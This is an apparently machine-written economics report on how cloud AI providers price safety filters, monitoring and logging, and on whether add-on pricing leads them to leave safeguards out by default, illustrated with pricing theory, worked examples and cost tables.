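# Selling AI safeguards as paid add-ons: does razor-and-blades pricing encourage leaving them out by default?

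## Safeguards in AI products and the ways they are priced

Firms that sell access to AI models also supply features meant to keep those models from doing harm. They include some of these features in the price of the model and charge separately for others. For example, a small retailer that wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions but cannot afford to train a model might rent one through Amazon Bedrock. On this service, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, runs models from more than a dozen developers and charges for the text that goes into and comes out of them.

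A retailer building a customer support chatbot on AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* can use a small model such as Google's Gemma 3 4B for a few cents per million tokens (a token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one). The price list has a separate section, with its own rates, for the content filter that would catch abusive or dangerous messages. In a very similar example, a support chatbot handling 1,000 queries an hour, AWS calculates that the content filter and a second filter for unwanted topics together cost $0.90 an hour. All of these filters are optional, and a retailer that does nothing gets the model without them.

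Broadly, a safeguard is anything that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model. A guardrail is a safeguard that runs outside the model and checks what goes in or comes out. The retailer's content filter would be one. A provider is a firm that develops a model or offers access to one. AWS is a provider, and so is Google, which made Gemma. The retailer is a deployer, because it builds the model into a service for other people. It rents a hosted model, which runs on the servers of a provider or cloud firm, and the retailer's software reaches it over the internet.

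### Where the safeguards sit

Some safeguards are part of the model itself. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model on human ratings so that it learns to give answers people judge helpful and harmless, and train it to withstand attacks they write themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes these safeguards as "baked into the model parameters", which are the numbers that training adjusts.

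A hosted model has no setting that turns off its trained refusals, and customers have no direct access to its parameters. Some providers do let customers train a model further on their own data, however, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists simple modifications to a model among the known ways around its safeguards. Providers also can't easily charge separately for trained refusals. The same parameters produce every answer, so the cost of safety training is included in the general price. The closest a provider could come is to sell two differently trained models at different prices.

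A retailer that skips the filter still gets a model with some safeguards. AWS tells customers that the models on Bedrock have built-in safety mechanisms and that further checks on input are an addition to them. But users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one initiative that crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The report's remedy is to layer safeguards, for instance by putting filters around a safety-trained model.

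Those filters run before and after the model. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the sequence. The user's prompt first goes through the checks the deployer has configured, which run in parallel to reduce delay. If any check flags the prompt, the user gets a stock message instead of an answer. Otherwise, the model's answer is checked too, and the guardrail either lets it pass, replaces it with a stock message or masks sensitive parts such as personal details.

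If a guardrail blocks a prompt, the deployer pays for checking the prompt but not for the model. If it blocks the model's answer, the deployer pays for both checks and for generating the answer.

Filters are easy to sell separately because they are separate pieces of software that a provider can meter and a deployer can do without. Most of them contain their own models, and each check uses extra computing power. But the technology doesn't require providers to make filters optional. Microsoft assigns a default guardrail to the models it sells through Foundry, its rival to Bedrock. In the older version of the Foundry portal, Microsoft lists what the default covers for text models: hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm in both prompts and answers, attempts in the prompt to break the model's rules, and copyrighted text or code in the answer.

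Any Foundry customer can make these filters stricter or looser, but turning them partly or wholly off requires Microsoft's approval. Microsoft considers only customers that are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme, so a small retailer would probably not qualify. On Bedrock, the retailer would have no filter unless it set one up, whereas Foundry would apply filters by default and might not let the retailer turn them off.

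Filters can also check more than the user's messages and the AI's replies. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through other software, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund, and its actions may be harmful even when the text looks harmless. Microsoft is previewing checks on the requests an agent sends to a tool and on the tool's responses.

Providers also monitor for misuse. A deployer buys a filter to control the content in its own product, whereas a provider monitors to catch customers who break its rules, stolen accounts and attacks on outsiders. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for this purpose for up to 30 days, and they may contain prompts and answers. A customer can have its content left out of these logs only with OpenAI's approval, and it then becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies. On Bedrock, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse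 detection*, automated detection may run as part of the service, and AWS can suspend a customer that breaks the terms or does not answer its questions.

Providers monitor some models more closely than others. AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with a temporary exception for some business customers. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged. That rule does not apply to OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download.

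According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the long retention is needed because sophisticated misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and a system that examines each exchange alone and then discards it will miss such misuse. Banks and other regulated firms objected to leaving their data with Anthropic, so the company lets them keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Anthropic charges nothing for this, though the customer's cloud provider will bill for the storage.

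Some of those customers can, for a limited time, use the Fable models with no retention. Even then, the real-time classifiers stay on for all traffic, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. This monitoring does not fit well with the idea of safeguards as paid extras, because the customers are asking for less of it, while the provider requires it and does not charge for it.

The remaining controls help a deployer supervise its own staff and products. The retailer might want a record of every conversation so that it can check what the chatbot told a customer who complains. AWS offers such logs but leaves them off by default. When a customer turns them on, AWS stores them in the customer's own account. A larger firm might want to stop its staff from launching an unfiltered chatbot. Microsoft lets a customer's administrators require a minimum set of guardrails across all the models the firm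 uses, and its Purview software adds auditing of prompts and answers.

Controls like these are the most natural ones to charge for separately or include only in a more expensive plan, since the firm that pays gets the benefit. OpenAI, for example, adds 10% to the price of its newer models for eligible customers who want their data kept in a chosen region. This is a privacy control and only loosely a safeguard against harm from a model, but it shows a provider charging extra for control.

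### Base models and open-weight models

The phrase "base model" has two meanings. Researchers use it for a model that has been pretrained to predict text but not yet trained to hold a conversation or refuse a request. In discussions of pricing, it means the product at its lowest price, before any paid extras, and that is the meaning used here. The AWS price list has separate entries for two forms of a Meta model, "Llama 2 Pretrained" and "Llama 2 Chat". Only the pretrained one is a base model in the researchers' sense, but Llama 2 Chat at its list price is a base model in the commercial sense, and its trained refusals are part of that product.

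Several of the safeguards depend on who hosts the model. Gemma is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its parameters (weights), so the retailer could rent it from AWS or run it on its own computer. AWS can filter and monitor the model if the retailer rents it, but a downloaded copy comes only with the trained safeguards. The retailer would then decide whether to add any filter or log, and Google would not see the conversations. A person who wants the model for fraud can download it on the same terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that developers cannot recall open-weight models after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily.

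### The comparison with razors and blades

Razor-and-blades pricing means selling one product cheaply to profit from a complement that buyers keep purchasing, as many printer makers do with ink. A loss leader is a product that a seller offers below cost to attract customers who will also buy profitable products. Versioning means selling a reduced and a full version of a product so that customers who value it more pay more.

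In the AI case, the cheap model would be the razor and the filter would be the blade. The analogy fits in that the filter fee recurs with every message, as the cost of ink recurs with every page. It fits poorly in that the retailer's chatbot will answer questions perfectly well without a filter, while a razor is useless without blades.

The razor-and-blades comparison also mixes two separate questions. The first is whether the base model is cheap because sales of safeguards subsidize it. The second is whether charging for safeguards leads vendors to leave them out by default, meaning out of what a customer gets without choosing anything.

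Filter sales subsidize the model only if the filter sells for more than it costs to run and enough deployers buy it for the profit to cover the provider's discount on the model. A low price for the model and a separate price for the filter do not establish this. Gemma 3 4B may be cheap because a small model takes little computing power.

Safeguards could be left out by default even without a razor-and-blades subsidy. A provider might sell its filters at cost and still find that many deployers decline them. Conversely, a provider that depended on profits from its filters would have a motive to turn them on for everyone and charge for them, though it would resist including them for free. Knowing whether one product subsidises another therefore doesn't settle which safeguards the retailer's chatbot will have when it launches.

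A deployer's reason to pay for a filter also depends on whom the filter protects. Some of the filters on the AWS list mainly serve the deployer. One checks that an answer agrees with the company's own documents, and a retailer that dislikes giving wrong answers about its returns policy has a clear reason to pay for it. A filter that stops the chatbot from helping a stranger write a convincing scam mainly protects the scam's victim, who neither sold the model nor bought it. Economists have long studied this kind of harm, which this report calls external harm. The retailer might suffer some embarrassment if the story got out, but most of the loss would be somebody else's, so the retailer has less reason to pay for the filter.

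## When selling a safeguard separately makes it pay to leave it out

According to Picker (2011), in *The Razors-and-Blades Myth(s)*, Gillette charged $5 for a razor and a first pack of blades from 1904 to 1921, while its patents kept other firms from making razors or blades that fitted its own. The $5 price was about a third of the average weekly wage in industry, and extra packs of a dozen blades cost $1. The firm threatened dealers who discounted, and in 1913 the Sears catalogue apologised to customers for having to charge the full price. These prices don't match the usual story, in which King Gillette, who invented the disposable razor blade, sold razors for next to nothing and got rich on the blades.

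Gillette's rivals Ever-Ready and Gem Junior sold a razor and seven blades for $1. Gillette didn't match that price until 1921, a few months before its patents ran out, when it cut its old model to $1 and introduced an improved one at $5. Its sales of razor sets rose from 2.1 million in 1920 to 4.2 million in 1921.

Picker also doubts the theory. If the profit is in the blades, a firm should sell only blades and let somebody else lose money on razors. A free razor doesn't tie a customer to the firm either, because a rival can give away razors too. So cheap razors make sense only if customers are loyal or if rivals cannot sell the blades. Gillette could block rival blades until 1921 but kept its razors expensive anyway. After 1921 it sold cheap razors and could no longer block rival blades, yet its profits rose. Picker can't fully explain this and suggests habit or better blades as possible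 reasons.

A firm that sells cheap access to a model is in roughly the position Gillette was in after 1921. The retailer's own software handles each message before and after the model does, so the retailer can send the text to another company's filter or write a simple one itself. It may still buy the provider's filter for convenience, much as loyal customers kept buying Gillette's blades.

A bigger problem for the analogy is that the chatbot works without a filter, so a model provider, unlike a razor maker, has to worry about customers who take the basic product and buy nothing else.

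### Recovering a loss on the model

Suppose a provider loses an amount L on each customer who buys the base model. A share q of those customers also buy the safeguard, at a price p, and it costs the provider c to supply. The provider recovers its loss if

q × (p − c) ≥ L

with all the amounts covering the same period. A provider that loses 2 per customer on the model and clears 4 on each safeguard needs half of its customers to buy the safeguard. If only 30% buy it, the provider can afford to lose at most 1.20 per customer.

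For razors, q is close to 1 because anyone who keeps using the razor keeps buying blades, but for an optional filter it could be almost anything. A public price list shows p but not q or c. A razor maker also loses money only once, when it sells the razor, while a provider that sells tokens below cost loses money every time the model answers. The provider therefore loses the most on heavy users who never buy the filter.

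A provider in that position would want q as high as possible, so a real loss on the model is a reason to include the safeguard.

### A hundred customers

Now suppose the provider makes money on the model. It has 100 customers and charges each of them 10 for the model without a safeguard, which is the most they would pay. The model costs 6 per customer to run, and a safeguard would cost another 1. Thirty customers, perhaps banks and hospitals, would pay 5 extra for the safeguard, while the other 70 would pay 0.50 extra. Each customer without it causes 3 in harm to third parties. The provider can't tell the two groups apart, so it has to offer everyone the same prices.

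If the provider includes the safeguard for everyone, it can raise the price by only 0.50 without losing the 70 customers who value it least. It collects an extra 50 from all 100 customers but spends 100 on the safeguard, so it is 50 worse off. If it sells the safeguard separately for 5, only 30 customers buy it, but the provider gains 4 on each sale after costs, or 120 in total.

A third option is to include the safeguard and raise everyone's price by 5. The 30 would stay, and the provider would again make 120 on their safeguards. But the 70 would leave, and the provider would lose the 4 it was making on each of them, or 280 in total. That would leave it 160 worse off, so it sells the safeguard separately and 70 customers go without.

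This is the wrong choice for everyone taken together. If all 100 customers have the safeguard, it is worth 185 to them (150 to the 30 and 35 to the 70) and prevents harm of 300 to outsiders. Subtracting the cost of 100 leaves a net benefit of 385. If only the 30 have it, the customers get 150, outsiders are spared 90 and the cost is 30, so the net benefit is 210, which is 175 less. Each of the 70 missing safeguards would have cost 1 and produced 3.50 of benefit, with 3 of it going to outsiders.

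In this example, the provider leaves the safeguard out even though it sells the model at a profit. The 120 it makes on safeguards could cover a loss of 1.20 per customer on the model, but the example doesn't require a loss.

Selling the model at a loss would change the answer. Suppose the model cost 11 to run and still sold for 10. Selling the safeguard separately would earn 120 and lose 100 on the model, for a profit of 20. Selling the two only together, for 15, would keep just the 30 customers who want the safeguard and earn 3 on each, for a profit of 90. The provider would therefore do better to stop selling the model alone. It might still offer the model cheaply if customers discovered only after some months that they needed the safeguard, but that is an extra assumption. On these numbers, versioning explains the missing safeguard better than razor-and-blades pricing does.

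### Versioning and damaged goods

Economists call a product a "damaged good" when the seller has deliberately made it worse so that it can charge more for the good version. In *Damaged Goods*, Deneckere and McAfee (1996) describe many examples and point out that the practice can leave the seller and every buyer better off, since the cheap version may reach people who would otherwise have bought nothing. But those gains don't account for harm to third parties, such as someone who loses money to a scam written with an unfiltered model.

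*Pricing Damaged Goods* (McAfee, 2007) gives the example of two Sharp DVD players. Both could play European discs, but Sharp covered the necessary button on the cheaper player's remote control with plastic, and enthusiasts cut a hole in the plastic.

McAfee works out exactly when this pays. Let v be what a customer would pay for the full product, w what the same customer would pay for the damaged one, and k the cost of making either. A seller with market power gains from offering both if

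(w − k) / (v − k)

falls as v rises, around the price the seller would charge for the full product alone. In words, the customers who value the full product most must also be the ones who lose proportionally the most from the damaged version. If every customer thought an unfiltered model was worth 90% of a filtered one, selling the unfiltered one would not pay. The discount needed to sell it would draw away too many customers who would have paid for the full product.

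The hundred customers meet the condition. If the safeguard is free to supply, k is 6 for both versions, and the ratio is 4/9, or 0.44, for the 30 and 4/4.5, or 0.89, for the 70. The provider still withholds the safeguard in this case, because including it for everyone would bring in 50, while selling it to the 30 would bring in 150.

According to McAfee, the ideal damaged product for a seller gives basic buyers nearly everything they want but leaves out what high-paying buyers need. Some safeguards fit this description well. For example, a bank may be unable to use a model without audit logs that a hobbyist would never open.

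Gillette's pricing in 1921 also looks more like this. Picker compares the $1 razor and the $5 razor to "freemium" pricing, where a firm offers a basic version free or cheaply and hopes some customers will upgrade.

Selling a damaged version isn't always profitable. *Second-degree Price Discrimination* (2025), which studies a monopolist with two versions whose features are fixed, finds that an inferior version can raise profits by letting the seller charge keen buyers more for the better one, but that under other conditions the seller should not use the feature this way. In *Fee or free?*, Fruchter, Gerstner and Dobson start from hotels that give guests free internet access and find that a seller with monopoly power can profit from including an add-on at no extra charge under some patterns of demand. Among the hundred customers, including the safeguard becomes more profitable than selling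 it separately once the 70 would pay more than 2.20 for it. At 2.20, the provider earns as much by including it for everyone (100 × 1.20) as by selling it to the 30 at 5.

A safeguard can be missing for reasons other than clever pricing. McAfee's argument that damaged goods reveal price discrimination depends on the damaged version being no cheaper to make, but a filter uses computing power, so leaving it out saves money. If the provider had no market power and sold the safeguard at its cost of 1, the 70 would still turn it down, because it is worth only 0.50 to them. They would go without it because nobody pays for the harm to outsiders, not because of the provider's pricing.

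If the 70 each valued the safeguard at 1.50, pricing *would* be the reason they went without it. They would all buy it at cost, but a provider with market power would make 50 by including it for everyone and 120 by selling it separately at 5, so it would sell it separately. In this example, pricing strategy explains the missing safeguard when the 70 value it at between 1 and 2.20, and the unpaid external harm explains it when they value it at less than 1. More competition among providers could fix the first problem but would do little about the second.

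### Whether competition would restore the safeguard

Competition may not even fix the first problem. *A Model of Add-on Pricing* (Ellison, 2003) studies two firms that each sell a basic product and an add-on, such as a hotel room and its minibar. The firms advertise only the basic price. Customers guess the add-on's price correctly but see it only after making the effort to visit. Half of the customers care a great deal about price, and the other half care less.

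Ellison finds that when customers are fairly similar, firms compete away the profits from add-ons by cutting the basic price. Everyone buys the add-on and pays the same total as if all prices had been public. This fits a standard argument, which Ellison associates with the Chicago school of economics, that add-on profits don't matter. But when the two groups of customers are different enough, each firm prefers to sell the add-on at a high price to the less price-sensitive half, and profits go up.

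In one case that meets Ellison's conditions, the bargain hunters are four times as sensitive to price as the other customers. The add-on costs nothing to supply and is worth about 0.23 to the bargain hunters and 0.90 to the others. If the firms could sell only the full product, every customer would pay 0.40 above cost. With add-on pricing, the basic product sells at 0.22 above cost and the add-on at 0.90. The bargain hunters save 0.18 but lose a feature worth 0.23 to them, and the others pay 0.72 more for the same product. Both groups are worse off, while the firms' profit per customer rises from 0.40 to 0.67.

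Firms don't start a price war, because a firm that cuts its basic price mostly attracts bargain hunters, who don't buy the add-on. The basic product again sells above cost. In Ellison's model, its price falls below cost if the add-on is valuable enough, but the firms can gain from add-on pricing without selling the basic product at a loss.

This part of the theory doesn't fit cloud services very well, because a provider like AWS publishes its filter prices. Ellison accepts that the secrecy assumption is a weak point. According to the abstract of the published version, *A Model of Add-on Pricing* (2005), if advertising is free in a simple extension of the model, an individual firm does better by abandoning add-on pricing, even though all the firms gain when they all use it.

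Firms can still leave the feature out when every price is public, a case Ellison also solves. With the same numbers as before, in one equilibrium the firms sell the basic product to the bargain hunters at 0.25 above cost and the full product to the others at 1.00 above cost. Public prices take away some of the firms' extra profit, but half of the customers still go without a feature that would cost nothing to give them. For some other values, there is a second equilibrium in which everyone buys the full product.

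### Add-ons that buyers overlook

In Ellison's model, all customers think ahead, but many real customers don't. Gabaix and Laibson (2005), in *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets*, cite a finding that only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought their printer, although the ink can cost ten times as much as the printer over its life.

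Gabaix and Laibson's main example is a hotel room that costs Hilton $100 to supply. Hilton advertises it at $80 because the average guest will spend another $20 on parking, phone calls and room service, which in the example cost Hilton nothing. A rival hotel could charge $100 with everything included and warn people about Hilton's extras. But a guest who heeds the warning does better to take Hilton's $80 room and avoid the extras, even if the inconvenience is equivalent to losing, say, $10. The warning therefore teaches guests to avoid Hilton's extras without winning the rival any customers. They call this the "curse of debiasing".

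This is the closest of the three theories to razor-and-blades pricing, because the extras subsidise the room. When competition leaves the firms no profit, the discount on the basic product equals the share of customers who don't think ahead multiplied by the markup on the add-on. That is the recovery condition from earlier, with L exactly equal to q × (p − c). The arrangement also needs enough customers who don't think ahead. With Hilton's numbers, it is certain to hold if fewer than half of guests are savvy.

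This theory is hard to apply to a content filter, though. Hilton's inattentive guests end up buying the extras that savvy guests avoid. But an inattentive retailer would probably launch its chatbot without ever thinking about a filter, and the provider would earn nothing from that inattention. The theory would fit better if something later forced the retailer to buy, such as an auditor who demanded records that only a more expensive plan provides.

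Overlooking a safeguard is also different from overlooking its price. Customers who don't think about filters will keep whatever the default is, including a filter that the provider turns on and charges for. Their inattention makes the default matter more, but it doesn't by itself give the provider a reason to leave the filter off.

### When the provider pays for the harm

Suppose the provider now has to pay for all the harm to outsiders, which it has ignored so far. Selling the safeguard separately still earns 120 from the 30 customers who buy it, but the 70 unprotected customers cause harm of 210, so the provider ends up 90 worse off. Including the safeguard for everyone still costs it only 50, so inclusion is now the better choice.

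| Provider's choice | Gain if it does not pay for harm | Gain if it pays for harm | Total net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell the safeguard separately at 5 | 120 | −90 | 210 |
| Include it and charge everyone 0.50 more | −50 | −50 | 385 |
| Include it, charge everyone 5 more and lose the 70 | −160 | −160 | 140 |

The gains are on top of the 400 the provider makes on the model alone. The baseline for the total net benefit is all 100 customers using the model without the safeguard.

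The provider earns 170 more by selling the safeguard separately than by including it, and the resulting harm comes to 210. Including it is therefore more profitable only if the provider bears more than about 81% of the harm. If a court made it pay for half, the provider would still sell the safeguard separately and treat the payments as a cost of doing business.

The third option, pricing out the 70, is not the best choice in the table because the provider makes 4 on each of them. If the model cost 8 to run, it would make only 2 on each. Charging 15 and losing the 70 would leave it 20 worse off (120 − 140), which is better than −50 or −90. A provider that pays for all the harm will price out the 70 if it makes less than about 2.43 on each of them. A provider that pays for none of the harm will never price them out if it makes any profit on them.

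*A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* describes something similar in ordinary software. A vendor that is liable for part of its customers' losses may invest more in security, but it also tends to use its prices to restrict use and so limit its liability. The losses in that model fall on customers rather than outsiders, but the motive is the same. Outsiders would be safe whether the 70 left or stayed with the safeguard, but when the provider makes 2 on each of them, losing the 70 lowers the total net benefit from 385 to 280.

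Chatbot users seem fairly sensitive to price. In a survey reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), 55–60% of paying users said that a 25% price increase would change their behaviour, though that could mean using the product less rather than cancelling. The increase in the example, from 10 to 15, is 50%, twice as large as the one in the survey.

The same survey undermines another assumption, that a safeguard is worth at least something to everyone. Content filtering was the second most common frustration, at 15.3%, behind made-up answers at 22.4%. The survey covered users of chat assistants, not firms building products, but a retailer might also dislike a filter that blocked its customers' innocent questions.

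Suppose the 70 would have to be *paid* 0.50 to accept the safeguard. To include it and keep them, the provider would have to cut everyone's price by 0.50. It would give up 50 and spend 100, for a loss of 150. Selling the safeguard separately and paying for all the harm would cost it only 90, so even full liability would not get the safeguard into the default product, although the total net benefit would still be higher with it (315 against 210). Making the filter more accurate might do more to get it included than raising the penalty.

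A provider could also charge for *removing* a safeguard. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* examines this idea for security updates. Customers pay for the right to decide whether to install updates, and those who accept automatic updates get a discount. For AI models, the version with the filter on would be the cheapest. A provider that paid nothing for external harm would have little reason to offer this pricing to the hundred customers, because the 30 who would have paid 5 for the filter would get it at the low price.

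A penalty can change the default even if it doesn't fall on the provider. *Selling a Single Item with Negative Externalities* (Chattopadhyay, Feamster and colleagues, 2019) models the sale of internet-connected devices such as cameras, which attackers have taken over and used to disrupt sites like Twitter. Such an attack doesn't harm the device's maker or owner. The maker can make the device safer by spending money on default security, and the owner can do so by putting effort into things like passwords.

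With no fine, the owner makes no effort, and anything the maker spends on security reduces its profit. If the *owner* is fined an amount y when attackers take over the device, and owners are worse at securing it than the maker is, they will pay more for a secure device, and the maker profits from supplying one. In the model, if the maker spends s and the owner does nothing, the chance of a takeover is e^(−s). The maker chooses the s that minimises s + y × e^(−s), the cost of security plus the expected fine, which gives s = ln y. With a fine of 10, it spends about 2.30 per device and the chance of a takeover drops to 10%.

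If owners are better at securing the device than the maker, they prefer to do it themselves, and default security only adds to the price. This is probably the best argument for selling some AI safeguards separately. A retailer knows which topics its chatbot should refuse far better than AWS does, and if it had to pay for the harm its chatbot caused, it might choose a better filter than any default. The argument is weaker for filters against scams or weapons advice, because the provider sees attacks on many customers and the retailer sees only attacks on itself. The outcome also depends on how the two firms split the cost, which *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models as bargaining over the fee for access. With no fine, Chattopadhyay and colleagues find that owners do nothing, however skilled they are, and the maker earns most by leaving security out.

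## What safety filters cost compared with the models they protect

In the example of the hundred customers, the safeguard cost a tenth as much as the model. In practice, the ratio varies widely. On Amazon Bedrock, two filters for a customer support chatbot cost about 28 times as much as one of the cheapest models, but only about 7% as much as one of the expensive ones. Some competing filters are free.

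### How providers charge for filters

AWS bills its text filters by the "text unit", a block of up to 1,000 characters. It rounds up, so a text of 5,600 characters counts as six units. On the August 2026 price list, the content filter costs $0.15 per 1,000 text units. The filter for unwanted topics ("denied topics") costs another $0.15. The filter for personal information costs $0.10, as does the check that an answer agrees with the customer's documents. Simple word lists are free.

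Providers price models by the token, so comparing the filter's price with theirs means converting text units to tokens. A token of English text is about four characters, so a full text unit is about 250 tokens and 1,000 units are about 250,000. The content filter therefore costs about $0.60 per million tokens. On the same price list, Gemma 4 E2B, one of Google's smallest models, costs $0.04 per million input tokens and $0.08 per million output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol costs $5.50 for input and $33 for output.

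AWS also sells some checks through a separate interface, where the deployer's software requests each one separately. The content filter costs $0.07 there, and a detector for attempts to talk the model out of its rules costs $0.08. The ordinary content filter combines the two for $0.15, so a deployer that needs only the first can pay less than half. Prices also vary by location, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists the ordinary filter at about €0.26 in its European Sovereign Cloud.

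Microsoft also bills in blocks of 1,000 characters, which it calls text records, and gives away the first 5,000 each month. Further records cost $0.38 per 1,000, according to *AI Content Safety*, Turbo360's cost guide for customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. That is about half the launch price of $0.75 announced in *Introducing Azure AI Content Safety* (Zarfati, 2023).

It is unclear whether Microsoft charges for the filters that Foundry applies by default. For some models, Microsoft tells customers only that they "might be billed separately". When Jonathan (2026) asked about this on Microsoft's support forum, in *What is the architectural relationship between Azure AI Content Safety*, a moderator on Microsoft's external staff replied that the guardrails are free to configure but that every check they run counts as paid usage. A year earlier, a volunteer moderator had told Singh (2025),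 in *Are we charged of the customized or the defaultV2 content filter*, that the default filter on OpenAI models costs nothing extra. The staff answer is newer and more authoritative, but both could be right because the volunteer was discussing OpenAI models specifically.

Google Cloud's safety filter, Model Armor, checks 2 million tokens a month for free and costs $0.10 per million after that. Some of Google's security subscriptions include 3 billion tokens a month, and the Gemini Enterprise subscription also includes the filter.

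Alibaba Cloud charges $6 per 10,000 calls for each type of check in *AI Guardrails*, however long the text is. Checks that use a large language model cost $8 or $16 per 10,000 calls or, for some of these checks, per 10,000 segments of up to 3,000 characters.

OpenAI still offers its moderation model for free, with limits on how fast customers can use it, and developers can now request its scores alongside an answer from GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the free access as part of the company's commitment to a safer AI ecosystem. The model only returns scores, so deployers have to do any blocking themselves. If the chatbot displays its answer word by word, the scores for that answer arrive only once it is complete.

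Mistral AI's *Pricing* lists the French developer's general moderation model, which looks for harmful text, as free too. But a deployer that wants to train a moderation model for its own needs on Mistral's platform must pay for the training, the storage and each use.

### The chatbot's bill

AWS calculates that the two filters for its support chatbot cost $0.90 an hour. It assumes 1,000 queries an hour, with an average query of 200 characters and an average answer of 1,500. Each query uses one text unit and each answer uses two, so the chatbot uses 3,000 units an hour, and the two filters together cost $0.30 per 1,000 units.

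The same traffic is about 50,000 input tokens and 375,000 output tokens. On Gemma 4 E2B, the input costs $0.002 and the output $0.03, for a total of about $0.03 an hour. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the input costs $0.275 and the output $12.375, for a total of $12.65. The table adds two models in between, using the price AWS set for Claude Sonnet 5 from September 2026.

| Model on Bedrock | Model cost per hour | Two filters at $0.90, relative to the model |
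|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | $0.03 | 28 times |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.51 | 1.8 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $5.78 | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $12.65 | 7% |

Rounding up raises the filters' cost in this example. AWS bills for 3,000 characters per query, though the chatbot handles only 1,700. If AWS charged for the exact length, the filters would cost $0.51 an hour, or 16 times the cost of Gemma 4 E2B.

The example also leaves out text that a real chatbot sends to the model with every query, such as the deployer's instructions and the earlier conversation. Suppose this adds 2,000 tokens, or about 8,000 characters. Gemma 4 E2B would then cost $0.11 an hour, and GPT-5.6 Sol would cost $23.65. If the filters check only the new message and the answer, they still cost $0.90 an hour, which is 8 times the cost of Gemma and 4% of the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol. If they check all of the text, they use 11 units per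 query and cost $3.30 an hour, which is 29 times the cost of Gemma and 14% of the cost of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The gap can be even wider for repeated text. AWS charges a tenth of the normal input price when OpenAI's models on Bedrock reuse text they have recently processed, but it lists no such discount for its filters.

A filter from another company may be much cheaper. This table shows the cost of running one basic content check on both the query and the answer for the same chatbot, excluding free allowances. The filters don't all check for the same things, and a cheaper one may miss more.

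| Filter | Price | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud, per call | $6 per 10,000 calls | $1.20 |
| Microsoft, using the price from Turbo360 | $0.38 per 1,000 text records | $1.14 |
| AWS, ordinary content filter | $0.15 per 1,000 text units | $0.45 |
| AWS, content check bought separately | $0.07 per 1,000 text units | $0.21 |
| Google Cloud | $0.10 per million tokens | $0.04 |
| Mistral AI | Free | $0 |
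| OpenAI | Free, with rate limits | $0 |

These sums are all small. The two AWS filters in the original example cost less than a tenth of a cent per query, so a retailer that makes a few dollars on an order should care more about whether the filters are worth that than about whether they cost more than the model. But over 30 days of continuous use, the filters cost $648 and Gemma 4 E2B costs $23, and a developer who chose the model for its price will probably notice the difference.

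In *Agent playground billing with an outrageous unexpected charge*, Noirot (2025), an Azure customer, reports testing some AI agents in Foundry and finding a €10 charge for "safety evaluation" the next morning. The evaluation cost about €20 per million tokens, against about €3 for the model itself. Microsoft had switched it on by default, and Noirot turned it off. This was an evaluation tool rather than one of the filters in the table, and one angry customer isn't much evidence. But his reaction shows a risk in turning safeguards on by default, which theory recommends for a provider that depends on selling them. If they are expensive, customers may turn them off as soon as they see the bill.

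### What happens as models get cheaper

If filter prices stay the same while model prices fall, filters make up more of the bill. If a model as good as GPT-5.6 Sol became available at a tenth of the price, the chatbot's model cost would drop from $12.65 to about $1.27 an hour, and the same two filters would go from costing 7% as much as the model to 71%.

A drop of that size could happen within a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the token price for a given level of benchmark performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. It also cites an estimate that the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold a year on another.

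Filter prices have also fallen, though in occasional steps. In December 2024, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced cuts of 80% for content filters and 85% for denied topics, bringing both to $0.15. The earlier prices were therefore $0.75 and $1.00, at which the filters for the example chatbot would have cost $5.25 an hour. The ordinary rate was still $0.15 in August 2026, 20 months later. The cost of a given level of model performance would have fallen about sevenfold in that time, even at the slowest of the rates above, 3.23-fold a year.

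Mistral's first moderation model cost $0.10 per million tokens (Mistral AI, *Mistral Moderation*, 2024). Its successor is free and also detects attempts to make a model break its rules (Mistral AI, *Mistral Moderation 2*, 2026). Alibaba Cloud, by contrast, began charging for its detector of such attempts in January 2026.

The filter's rising share of the bill matters mainly to deployers that keep using models of about the same quality. If a deployer spends its savings on a better model, its model bill may hardly change, and so the filter's share may hardly change either. A retailer whose chatbot only answers questions about delivery times has little reason to upgrade, so the filter's share of its bill would rise. Retailers like this may also be among the customers least willing to pay for a filter, like the 70 in the earlier example.

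### Using a language model as the filter

Checking text can cost more than producing it if the model that does the checking is bigger than the one that writes the answers, so a filter that costs 28 times as much as the model may not carry a large mark-up.

OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard models judge a text against a policy that the deployer writes. On Bedrock, AWS charges $0.07 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million output tokens for the smaller one, which has about 20 billion parameters. The model processes the whole policy again for every check, so the length of the policy affects the cost more than the length of the messages does.

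Suppose the retailer's policy is 1,000 tokens long and covers both harmful content and unwanted topics, and the model writes 100 tokens for each verdict. Checking the query and the answer separately takes 2,425 input tokens, of which 2,000 come from reading the policy twice and 425 from the messages. At 1,000 queries an hour, the input costs $0.17 and the output $0.04, for a total of $0.21 an hour.

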